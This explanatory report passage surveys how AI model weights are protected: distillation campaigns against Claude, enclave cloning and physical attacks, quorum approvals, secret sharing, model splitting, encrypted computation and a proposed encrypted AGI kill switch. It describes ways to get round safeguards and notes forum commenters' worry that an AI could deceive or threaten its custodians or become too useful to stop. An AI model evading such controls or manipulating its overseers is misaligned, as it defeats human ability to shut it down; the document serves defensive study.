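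- MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Other companies confirmed seeing some of the same behaviour on their own services. When Anthropic caught MiniMax, MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training but already had more than 13 million exchanges.

The reported numbers have since grown. In a letter that Reuters saw in June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

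| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which a legitimate customer's automated software could easily send. A limit on each account would therefore have caught little unless it also restricted ordinary businesses.

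The US government made similar accusations the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It advises AI companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. It also urges them to share information with each other, since the copiers spread their requests over several providers.

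### How strong the distillation evidence is

China's government rejects the accusations. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's AI progress to self-reliance, but that neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, any of the companies had answered the specific allegations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

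Some independent researchers also had doubts. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for it. Anthropic and the agencies published their detailed accounts in September. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

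The agencies' document contains at least one error. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI gives that model's weights away. And it alleges that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's September report says most requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently an attempt by Zhipu that Anthropic largely stopped.

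The evidence that large numbers of disguised accounts harvested answers is fairly strong. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its account records, but several American companies have reported the same kind of activity, and Anthropic's description is detailed enough that a false one would be risky to publish. It is much less certain how much of the resulting models' ability comes from those answers, because the companies also did their own research.

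Black-box tests for copied models can give a false positive when a service secretly forwards requests to the original model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. An investigator testing Kimi through that service could have found a near-perfect match with Claude and concluded that Moonshot had stolen the weights, when Claude itself was answering.

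### Why distillation is hard to stop

Banning accounts achieves little by itself. Claude isn't officially available in China, so the companies go through resellers, which create accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment details. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all the accounts together.

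A copier may not need an account. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such transcripts. In such cases, the developer would see only ordinary customers asking real questions.

Another defence is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Copiers have found ways around some of these measures, and Anthropic has responded with new ones. The US agencies suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, but they report that copiers check the quality of what they collect to detect this. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

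Stronger safeguards do seem to have deterred one distillation campaign from using Fable, though they didn't stop the campaign. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but Fable's restrictions on hacking questions degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

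Blocking dangerous subjects may not be enough either. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a leading model's general reasoning can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects.

The law offers limited help. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of use, but The Next Web calls it "not obviously illegal" and adds that American AI companies face lawsuits over training material they did not license. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed US law, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to technology used through the cloud. Even if it passed, companies would have to find out who was behind each account.

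### Why an unauthorised instance can pass inspection

Someone who starts a second instance inside the developer's own data centre doesn't have to move the weights out or ask suspicious questions. Secure enclaves would not expose the extra instance either, because attestation shows which software is running, but not how many instances there are. If an operator starts the same software twice, both instances have the same hash and get valid signatures.

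A fresh random number in each request proves that a signature is new, but the second instance can sign a fresh number too. A service that gives the decryption key to any enclave with a valid attestation would therefore give it to both. The operator could send the auditors' questions to one instance and use the other for something else. If the monitoring relies on records, each instance's record would look complete but would omit the other's activity.

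Researchers call this a cloning attack, and it is a practical problem for ordinary software. In *No Forking Way* (2023), Samira Briongos and colleagues examined 72 applications built for Intel's SGX enclaves and found that about 20 percent were vulnerable. Some of the vulnerable applications used counters that can only go up. These counters stop an operator from restarting a program from old data, but not from running two instances at once.

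CloneBuster lets an enclave detect a copy of itself on the same machine without outside help. The two copies share the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, so each can leave patterns of activity there that the other recognises. CloneBuster can't detect a copy on a different machine, which is where an unapproved copy of a large model would probably run, since a large model usually occupies several processors or whole servers.

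### Detecting forks by comparing histories

Another approach comes from work on untrusted file servers. In 2004 Jinyuan Li and colleagues presented SUNDR, a system for storing shared files on a server that might be dishonest. Whenever a user changes a file, that user's software signs a record of the changes it has seen so far.

Suppose Ann edits a file and the server hides her edit from Ben, who then edits the old version. The file now has two histories, one with only Ann's edit and one with only Ben's. If the server later shows Ben's edit to Ann, her software will detect that his signed record leaves out her change. To avoid this, the server must hide each user's edits from the other forever. Even then, Ann and Ben can discover the fork by comparing records over any other channel. This property is called fork consistency, and it makes forks detectable but doesn't prevent them.

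Marcus Brandenburger and colleagues adapted the idea to enclaves in 2017, calling their version lightweight collective memory. The enclave numbers every operation and links it to the previous one with a hash. Each client remembers only the number and hash of its own latest operation and sends them with its next request. An enclave that has missed part of that history can't match them. Clients also learn when a majority of them has confirmed an operation. In tests, adding this protection to a simple enclave database reduced its speed to 72 to 98 percent of the original.

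A language model service could keep a linked record in the same way and give its customers receipts. An auditor could then detect a receipt that didn't belong to the official record. But this works only if people on both sides of the fork are willing to compare. Ann and Ben have a reason to compare because they are victims of a dishonest server. Someone who deliberately runs an unconstrained copy has no reason to show anyone a receipt, so in that case the check has to happen before the copy can start.

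### Why two majorities must overlap

ROTE, which Sinisa Matetic and colleagues published in 2017, was designed to stop an operator from restoring an enclave's old data or running several instances of it. It keeps records on a group of machines because a single machine can't be trusted to keep them. When an enclave saves its state, enclaves on the other machines record a new counter value for it. After a restart, the enclave gets the latest value from the group and won't continue from older data. The system's security depends on enough members of the group confirming each step.

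The same principle could apply to starting a model. Suppose five organisations, A to E, each keep a register of running instances, and a model may start only with approval from three of them. A, B and C approve the official instance and record it. A second instance also needs three approvals, but only D and E have no record of the first. At least one approval must therefore come from A, B or C, which will notice the conflict and can refuse.

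If the rule required only two approvals, A and B could approve one instance while C and D approved another, and none of the four would notice. In general, two groups of k members chosen from n share at least

2k − n

members. With three of five this is 1, and with two of five the groups need not overlap at all.

One shared member is enough only if that member is honest. If C is corrupt, it can join A and B in approving one instance and D and E in approving another. The overlap must be larger than f to tolerate f dishonest members. Requiring four of five approvals gives an overlap of three, so at least two honest members would see both requests even if one member is corrupt. However, the model then can't start when two members are unavailable.

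Machines also crash, and the group has to know when it can approve a replacement. A common solution in distributed systems is a lease, an approval that expires unless the instance renews it. With one-hour leases, the group could wait an hour after losing contact with a machine and then approve a new instance, since the old one should have stopped by then. A company that serves millions of customers would also need many instances at once, so the registers would have to number each one and count them.

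These systems were built for files, databases and other ordinary programs. Nobody appears to have published a version that tracks the running instances of a large language model, so the overhead and reliability of one at that scale are unknown. It would work only if the model could not run without approval, for example because the decryption key was released only after approval. A thief with unencrypted weights could ignore the registers.

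### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat widely used enclaves with cheap equipment. Each involves placing a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 to access protected data on Intel and AMD machines. WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the secret key that an Intel enclave uses to sign attestations. In October Georgia Tech and Purdue also took part in TEE.fail, which extended the approach to newer Intel and AMD systems with the latest type of memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000.

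An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a false statement that a program on an unprotected machine is running in an enclave. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for AI processors, so an operator could run an AI model outside an enclave while customers believed it was inside one. That operator could copy the decrypted weights or remove the monitoring, and remote checks would still succeed.

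Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist such physical attacks, and they did not announce fixes. They can fix some other flaws, such as StackWarp, which researchers at the German security institute CISPA disclosed in January 2026. StackWarp let a machine's operator interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines through software alone, and AMD provided an update. Customers still depend on locks, cameras and guards to prevent physical attacks, and the data centre's owner controls these.

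Keeping the registers in different buildings under different owners would limit the damage, because a key stolen from one machine would not by itself produce a majority of approvals. But if the attack targets the machine running the model, its operator can copy the weights from memory while the registers all work correctly and approve what looks like a single, properly protected instance.

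## How would a quorum over copying or running a model work?

Several parties might have to agree before anyone can access the weights file, decrypt it, or start the model, or before the model can produce each answer. Requiring agreement to access the file adds little computation, but it has no effect once somebody has a usable copy. If every answer needs agreement, the requirement holds for as long as the model runs, because no single party ever has the whole model in usable form. However, the methods with the strongest mathematical guarantees still make a language model thousands of times slower.

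### Approval by procedure

The simplest quorum is a rule in the software that controls access to the weights. Anthropic's requirement that a second person approve access is the smallest version. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. An engineer asks to copy the weights and names the file, the destination and how long the access should last.
2. The software forwards the request and waits until enough other people have approved it.
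3. It issues a temporary credential that works only for that file and destination.
4. It logs the request and the approvals where the engineer can't edit them.

Approvers should approve the exact command, because if they see only the word "maintenance", the engineer can use the credential for something else. Changes to the list of approvers also need a quorum, because an engineer who can edit the list alone could add a second account and use it to approve their own request.

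A quorum check enforced only by software does not protect the weights file itself, which is stored on disk in readable form. The software only blocks requests that lack approval. An administrator who can switch off the check, or a hacker with the administrator's password, can copy the weights without anyone else's agreement.

### Splitting the key to encrypted weights

If the owner encrypts the weights, storage operators can't read them, and the quorum only has to control the key. The owner can divide the key among the quorum's members using secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A single share reveals nothing about the key, and the members can still rebuild the key if one share is lost. If the owner instead cut the key into five pieces, each piece would reveal a fifth of it, and losing one would make the weights permanently unreadable.

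Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. For a 3-of-5 quorum, the owner draws a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each of five holders a different point on it. Any three holders can combine their points to reconstruct the parabola and find the secret. The calculation uses only remainders after division by a prime number, so the size of a share gives no hint about the secret.

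Suppose the secret is 42, the prime is 97, and the owner randomly picks 15 and 7 as the other two coefficients:

f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x² (mod 97)

| Holder | f(x) before taking the remainder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 53 |
| 4 | 214 | 20 |
| 5 | 292 | 1 |

To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by fixed factors and add the results. The factor for holder i is the product of j / (j − i) over the other two participants j. For holders 1, 3 and 5 this gives

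- holder 1: (3 × 5) / (2 × 4) = 15/8
- holder 3: (1 × 5) / (−2 × 2) = −5/4
- holder 5: (1 × 3) / (−4 × −2) = 3/8

Fractions also have a meaning modulo 97. Since 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 85. The three factors become 14, 23 and 61, and

14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 1 = 2176 = 22 × 97 + 42.

The remainder is the secret, 42.

Two holders learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 3 know the shares 64 and 53, but for each possible secret from 0 to 96, exactly one curve fits those shares. For example, 0 + 71x + 90x² produces the same two shares and a secret of 0. Without a share from another holder, no amount of computing power can show which curve is the right one.

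Real systems do the same with a much larger prime and a key of, say, 256 bits. Each share is about as long as the key, even if the weights take up a terabyte. The organisation can lose any two of the five shares and still decrypt its model. The holders can also renew their shares without changing the key, by adding to each share the corresponding value of a random parabola that is zero at x = 0. A thief who steals one share before a renewal and two after it can't combine the three to recover the key.

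### After the key is back in one piece

Secret sharing protects the key only until somebody uses it. To decrypt the weights, a machine has to collect three shares and calculate the key, 42. Whoever controls that machine can keep the key and decrypt the weights again without the quorum. Encrypting the weights with a new key afterwards doesn't help if that person also kept the old encrypted file.

Reliably deleting the key would not be enough either. An ordinary computer needs the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and someone with sufficient access can copy them from there and use the copy without the key.

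Another weakness is that the person who splits a key has seen it. The holders can avoid this by creating the key together. Each holder picks a random curve and sends each of the others a different point on it. Each then adds up their points from all the curves. The key is the sum of the curves' values at x = 0, which nobody ever calculates.

### Approving a new instance without rebuilding a key

A threshold signature lets a quorum use a key without combining its members' shares. Suppose the five holders share a signing key instead of a decryption key, and an operator asks them to approve starting a specific model on a specific machine. A public formula turns the request into a number H. In BLS, a common scheme, the valid signature is H raised to the power of the secret key.

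With the numbers above, the signature is H⁴². The calculation takes place in a number system where H⁹⁷ = 1, so only the remainder of an exponent after division by 97 matters. Holders 1, 3 and 5 send H⁶⁴, H⁵³ and H¹, and anyone can combine them:

(H⁶⁴)¹⁴ × (H⁵³)²³ × (H¹)⁶¹ = H²¹⁷⁶ = H⁴²

Nobody has calculated 42 at any point, and with numbers of realistic size, working back from H⁴² to 42 is infeasible. The signature covers only this request, so a second instance would need a new signature. The registers of running instances, whose majorities have to overlap, could issue their approvals this way.

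However, a signature requirement only works on machines that enforce it, and a thief with decrypted weights can ignore it, just as they can ignore the registers. Threshold signatures prevent forged approvals, but a separate safeguard has to keep the weights on machines that check for signatures.

### Releasing keys only to enclaves

Secure enclaves could do that, and current software already provides some of the parts. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a common format for publishing weights. Each weight matrix is encrypted with its own random key, and those keys are encrypted with a master key. The file also contains rules for when a remote server, called a key broker, may release the master key. A digital signature on the file's header reveals any change to those rules. The file can circulate publicly because the weights can't be read without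 the master key.

The format falls short of enforcing a quorum in two ways. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key broker is trustworthy and do not address how to protect it, so a single organisation can still release the key. The format also lets an authorised user decrypt the weights in an ordinary Python program and copy them, so it would not prevent a leak like Mistral's, in which the recipient had legitimate access.

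Splitting the master key among several brokers and insisting on enclaves would close both gaps:

1. An enclave loads an approved program and creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware signs a statement that contains the program's hash and the public key.
3. Each broker checks the statement against its own rules. If it agrees, it encrypts its share so that only this enclave can read it.
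4. The enclave combines the shares, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. The approved program has no function for exporting either the key or the weights.

This combines known techniques, but nobody seems to have published a test of them together on a large language model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) described shared control through enclaves as hypothetical and called for a proof of concept.

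Enclaves are fast enough. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they added less than 7 percent overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that they lengthened the wait for the first token from Llama 3.1 8B by between 11.2 percent for long inputs and 38.3 percent for short ones. Systems that keep only the sensitive parts of a model in an enclave and run the rest on an unprotected GPU are slower. For example, *SecureInfer* (2025) took about twice as long as the GPU alone.

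*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that enclaves are the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. Enclaves require trusting the chip maker and also whoever guards the building, because researchers have demonstrated cheap physical attacks on them.

### Dividing the model itself

The owner can split the model's weights instead of a key. Each party holds a different part of the model and must run that part for every answer. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied this approach at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

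In one example, Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the others. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting activations to Bob, who finishes the calculation. If they want to train the model further, Bob sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither can use the model alone, and the only extra work is the communication between them.

But Bob could try to train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem: given the training data and all the weights except the missing part, how much training does it take to restore the model's performance? They define the hardness of the problem as

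hardness(α) = min over retraining methods of E[C′(α) / C(α)]

C(α) is the number of training steps the original model needed to achieve a fraction α of its final improvement, C′(α) is the number needed to reach that level again with one part missing, and E is the average over random variation between training runs. A hardness of 1 means the attacker needs as many steps as training from scratch, and a hardness near 0 means splitting the model offers almost no protection.

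The team trained several networks, erased one layer at a time and retrained them. Two of them, AlexNet and ResNet50, recognise images. Of the others, A3C and Rainbow played Atari games, and IMPALA played 28 levels of a three-dimensional environment called DeepMind Lab. The attacker could retrain the whole network or only the missing layer. For A3C, the team also tried a larger replacement layer and different random starting weights, but neither helped.

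Both image networks needed about 40 percent of their original training to recover fully. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse model needs far less. Without its first layer, ResNet50 regained 90 percent of its original improvement with about 2 percent of the training it first took to reach that level.

The amount of retraining needed depended heavily on the type and position of the missing weights, and only slightly on their number. This is clearest in the figures for A3C, which are averages over ten runs with the less intensive of the two main retraining methods.

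| Missing part of A3C | Number of weights | Share of original training needed for full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 8,192 | 68% |
| Second convolutional layer | 32,768 | 48% |
| Third convolutional layer | 36,864 | 40% |
| Fully connected layer | 1,179,648 | 34% |
| Output that chooses the move | 9,216 | 29% |
| Output that estimates the score | 512 | 11% |

The first layer contains less than 1 percent of the weights but was twice as hard to replace as the fully connected layer, which contains 93 percent. The team also built small and large versions of AlexNet, with 7 million and 55 million weights, and found no significant difference in hardness.

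Game-playing networks were generally harder to complete than image networks, partly because a damaged player no longer reaches the situations it needs to learn from. When the attacker had Rainbow's stored record of games by the trained player, the training needed for full recovery fell from about 70 percent to between 38 and 51 percent. An owner who divides a model would therefore also have to guard the model's logs.

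All of these figures are upper limits. Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and expected that much faster ones exist.

### Whether splitting would protect a language model

Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements on a current large language model. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little work on splitting models for shared control, and the newer systems focus mostly on speed and privacy.

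The 2018 results give some reason for pessimism, because ResNet50 was much easier than AlexNet to restore to partial performance. ResNet50 is a residual network, in which each layer adds to a running result instead of replacing it, and language models are residual networks too. Developers can also remove whole layers from a language model and repair it with further training, as Meta did when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to 3 billion weights. A thief who lacks a few layers might be able to do something similar. But most thieves could not pay even 10 percent of the cost of training a leading model.

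Plain splitting requires every party to take part, and adapting it to tolerate absent members makes the problem worse. To let any three of five parties run the model, the owner could cut it into ten equal pieces and withhold each piece from a different pair of parties. Any three parties would then have all ten pieces between them, but any two would be missing only one, so two dishonest parties would start with nine tenths of the model. With secret sharing, they would have none of it.

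In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) split Llama 3.1 8B across machines. The model's owner kept the first and last layers, and servers elsewhere on the internet ran the others. Three servers did each piece of work so that the owner could compare their results. The model produced about 40 tokens per second on one machine, 2.7 to 4.3 with the middle layers on one remote server, and about 1 with those layers divided between two.

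They argue that the model stays safe as long as one server is honest, because the others can't assemble all of it. This assumes nobody retrains the missing layers. The design also doesn't subject the owner to a quorum, since the owner coordinates the work and gave the servers their parts.

A newer approach keeps changing the parts so that stolen pieces stop fitting together. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, insert random transformations that cancel out at the boundary between two parties. If the first party's last matrix is A and the second party's first matrix is B, they can replace A with TA and B with BT⁻¹:

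(BT⁻¹)(TA) = BA

The model's answers stay the same. But if a thief copies TA now and copies the second part after the parties have switched to a different matrix S, the two parts combine into BS⁻¹TA, which is a broken model. Changing the transformation every 30 seconds made answers 3 percent slower and used 10 percent more graphics memory.

This forces a thief to copy all the parts at nearly the same time or to work out how they fit together, perhaps by further training. The model's safety depends on how much work that repair takes. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets the standard that extracting a usable model from such a system must take more computation than training one from scratch. In Martic's terms, the hardness would have to be 1, the highest possible value, and splitting alone fell well short of that for the image networks.

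### Computing on secret-shared weights

Secure multi-party computation removes the risk of retraining, because each party holds a random-looking share of every weight instead of a readable part of the model. The parties can compute with these shares without combining them.

Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021), in *CryptGPU*, use a 2-of-3 version. The owner writes every number as the sum of three random pieces, and each party gets two of them. Suppose a weight is 20 and an input is 3, again modulo 97. The owner might write

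- the weight as 50 + 30 + 37 = 117, which leaves 20
- the input as 10 + 40 + 50 = 100, which leaves 3

Multiplying the two sums gives nine products, and for each of these at least one party has both pieces.

| Party | Pieces of the weight | Pieces of the input | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 30 | 10, 40 | 10×50 + 10×30 + 40×50 | 84 |
| B | 30, 37 | 40, 50 | 40×30 + 40×37 + 50×30 | 9 |
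| C | 37, 50 | 50, 10 | 50×37 + 50×50 + 10×37 | 64 |

The remainders add up to 157, and subtracting 97 leaves 60, the correct product of 20 and 3. The remainders are also three pieces of the result, so the parties can continue with the next step after exchanging some masked numbers. Additions and multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation and work well in this form. Comparisons, exponentials and divisions need many more messages between the parties.

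Tan and colleagues processed an image with ResNet-152, a network of about 60 million weights, in roughly 25 seconds. Their system is secure if one of the three parties tries to learn the weights but otherwise follows the rules. However, any two parties can pool their pieces and read the whole model. In every such quorum, a group large enough to run the model is also large enough to copy it.

In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the computational overhead at more than 24 times for each multiplication, and in 2024 Reuel and colleagues cited a hundredfold slowdown for the best encrypted methods. The slowdown has been greater for language models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a three-party system called PUMA was the first to run one with 7 billion weights and took about five minutes per token. That is about 12,000 times slower than the 40 tokens per second Shrestha's team got from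 a similar model on one machine, although the hardware differed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system running on ordinary processors.

Graphics processors have made small models much faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) processed 128 tokens in 1.1 seconds with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and in 5.1 seconds with the larger GPT-Neo. The two servers also needed single-use random keys, which took up 12 gigabytes per run for GPT-2 and 66 for GPT-Neo. In the standard setup the weights are public and only the user's text is secret, but the method can also work with secret-shared weights, as a quorum would require.

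Larger quorums take longer to run a model. In *Federated Inference* (2026), one calculation with a small network took 72 milliseconds with two parties, 108 with three and 158 with four, excluding communication delays. Other designs handle larger groups, and *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 11 to 63 parties.

These systems usually hide the question as well as the weights, because they are designed for privacy. This could be a disadvantage for a quorum, since parties who can't see the question can limit how often the model runs but can't judge what it is being used for. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private computation could make misuse harder to monitor, and suggest identity checks, usage limits and inspection of the answers where the system reveals them. A quorum could also share only the weights and let every party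 read the questions.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption allows one machine to do all the computation without being able to read the numbers it works on. Anyone can add or multiply two encrypted numbers and get the encrypted result, but only the holder of the key can decrypt it. If the weights are encrypted and a quorum shares the key, the machine's operator can't use the model alone, because its answers are encrypted.

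CKKS, the encryption scheme that recent systems for language models use, supports only approximate addition and multiplication. Programmers have to approximate all other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation. A slow operation called bootstrapping restores that capacity, and running a large model requires bootstrapping many times.

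In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the increase in computation at more than a thousandfold, with a similar increase in storage. More recent work has run a model with 8 billion weights. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B in 366 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. In November, You, Yang and colleagues (*TurboFHE*) took 95 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25 seconds on eight. These times cover only processing the prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for generating the answer, about 3,900 times slower than Shrestha's unencrypted model.

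Even these figures are too optimistic for a quorum, because the systems encrypt the user's prompt but not the weights. Fan and colleagues state that the server holds the weights in readable form, and that they do not try to protect the weights. Most of their calculation consists of multiplying encrypted numbers by readable weights. If the weights were encrypted too, nearly every multiplication would involve two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation. Encrypting billions of weights would also require far more memory.

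If the same key protects the weights and the answers, an operator could send the key holders a piece of the encrypted model and call it an answer. Before decrypting anything, the key holders would need proof that it came out of the approved calculation, which adds further overhead. The security of the encryption depends on a lattice problem, known as RLWE, remaining hard to solve.

### An encrypted kill switch

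*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a post on an online forum, takes this idea further by proposing to train and run the AI entirely under homomorphic encryption, so that it can't read or write unencrypted messages without the key. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) A quorum of m out of n custodians must approve all input and output. A program combines their shares to rebuild the key, and indistinguishability obfuscation is meant to hide that key even from whoever runs the program.

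The custodians watch what the AI reads and writes. If they see dangerous behaviour, they destroy their shares. With a 3-of-5 quorum, destroying any three shares leaves only two, so nobody can communicate with the AI again. A stolen copy of its weights would also be useless.

The post lists many weaknesses. The AI might break the encryption, or someone might steal enough shares. Somebody has to choose the custodians, who might not recognise harmful behaviour. Passing every message through a quorum would create a bottleneck, and the computation required would make the system uncompetitive. More shares would improve security but make the system less stable.

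Commenters mostly objected that the AI could manipulate or deceive the custodians instead of breaking the encryption, because the custodians have to read the decrypted messages to judge them. The author agreed that humans are the weakest point and described the scheme as a marginal improvement that makes theft harder.

Another commenter argued that a physical off switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would achieve nearly the same thing. An AI could get around either switch by exploiting a hardware flaw, threatening the key holders or becoming so useful that nobody wants to stop it. The author replied that a physical switch can't stop a copy that has already left the building, whereas encrypted weights stay useless wherever they are taken. The custodians could also remain anonymous, which would make them harder to threaten. The author concluded that both kinds of switch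 should be used.

The reply about stolen copies is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves two practical problems. First, a custodian can copy a share of the key before destroying it, so the others can never be sure that the key is gone. Second, the technology is much further away than the thread suggests. Current systems take minutes per token for a small model with readable weights, training takes far more computation than answering questions, and there is no practical way to obfuscate a program this large.

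### Making a decentralised system hard to fork

*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (Goertzel, 2026) proposes encrypting only a thin layer of a system. Goertzel works on SingularityNET, a project to build AI on a network of independently owned computers. Most of the project's code is public, so anyone could copy part of the network and give it harmful goals.

The proposal concerns Hyperon, a system that reasons in logical steps as well as with a neural network. At each point, many next steps are possible, and a component called inference control chooses one. Goertzel considers this choice the hardest part of logical reasoning at scale. Inference control has to learn from experience which steps tend to work, and lessons from many fields should make it better than lessons from one.

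The network would store this component only as secret shares on many computers. When the system needs to choose a step, the computers would select it by multi-party computation and reveal only the result, such as "look up this premise" or "refuse the task". Ordinary reasoning would run unencrypted at full speed. The size of the quorum would depend on the risk. A harmless question might need none, while a task that combines biology, chemistry and security might need several trusted computers from each field, independent checkers and a separate governance group.

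The aim is to make the whole network very capable while keeping anything a thief could extract within a given budget below a danger threshold. Goertzel argues that this need not make the system much less capable, because if several ways of reasoning are almost equally good, the designers can choose the one that is hardest to steal. That works only if one of the good ways depends on many computers, and the post includes no experiment showing that one does.

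Goertzel acknowledges several gaps:

- A thief could observe the system for long enough to train an imitation of the protected component.
- An authorised group could itself ask for something harmful.
- One person could pose as many members and manufacture a quorum.
- A single debugging log could expose the component in readable form.
- A young network has not yet learned enough for the protected part to matter.

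Martic's results raise the question of how much training a thief with the rest of the system would need to replace the missing component. The protected layer is thin, but that doesn't necessarily make it easy to replace, since in A3C the smallest layers were sometimes the hardest. To find out, someone would have to remove the component from a working system and measure how much training it takes to rebuild it.

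### The designs compared

| Design | What it stops | What it trusts | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by procedure | One person copying the weights through the normal system | Administrators and the access software | A short wait per request | In use |
| Secret-shared decryption key | Fewer than k holders decrypting the weights | Whoever rebuilds the key | A short wait at each decryption | Established for keys in general |
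| Threshold signature | Forged approvals for starting an instance | The machine that checks the signature | Very small | Established elsewhere, apparently not used for starting models |
| Split key released only to enclaves | An operator copying the key or weights with software | Chip maker, approved program, physical guards | About 7 to 38% slower | Parts exist, the whole is untested |
| Divided model | One party running the model alone | The missing part being expensive to retrain | From 3% for changing the parts to about 40-fold when split over the internet | Research prototypes |
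| Secret-shared weights | Fewer than k parties reading or running the model | No k parties colluding | Minutes per token at 7 billion weights | Research prototypes |
| Encrypted weights | The operator reading the weights or answers | Key holders and the encryption | More than the 1.6 minutes per token for encrypted prompts | Large models run with encrypted prompts only |
| Encrypted kill switch | Use of a stolen copy, or of the AI after enough shares are gone | Custodians' judgement, encryption and obfuscation | Far beyond current computing | Forum proposal |
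| Goertzel's protected control layer | Copying the part that guides the reasoning | Honest members and a component that is hard to imitate | Unmeasured | Early draft |

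## Who requires or proposes more than one approval today?

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights of its more capable models. The company set this rule for itself and can change it. California's AI safety law requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it does not set a minimum number of approvers. Proposals to require approval from a quorum of countries go much further, but nobody has put one into practice.

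### Anthropic's two-party rule

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, recommended two-party control for every system that AI companies use to develop, train, host or run their leading models. Nobody would have permanent access to these systems. An engineer who needed access would give a business reason, and a coworker would have to approve access for a limited time. The post noted that large technology companies already used this method widely against insiders and advanced attackers, and argued that small AI companies had the resources to use it too. It said governments could start by requiring it of the AI and cloud companies they buy from.

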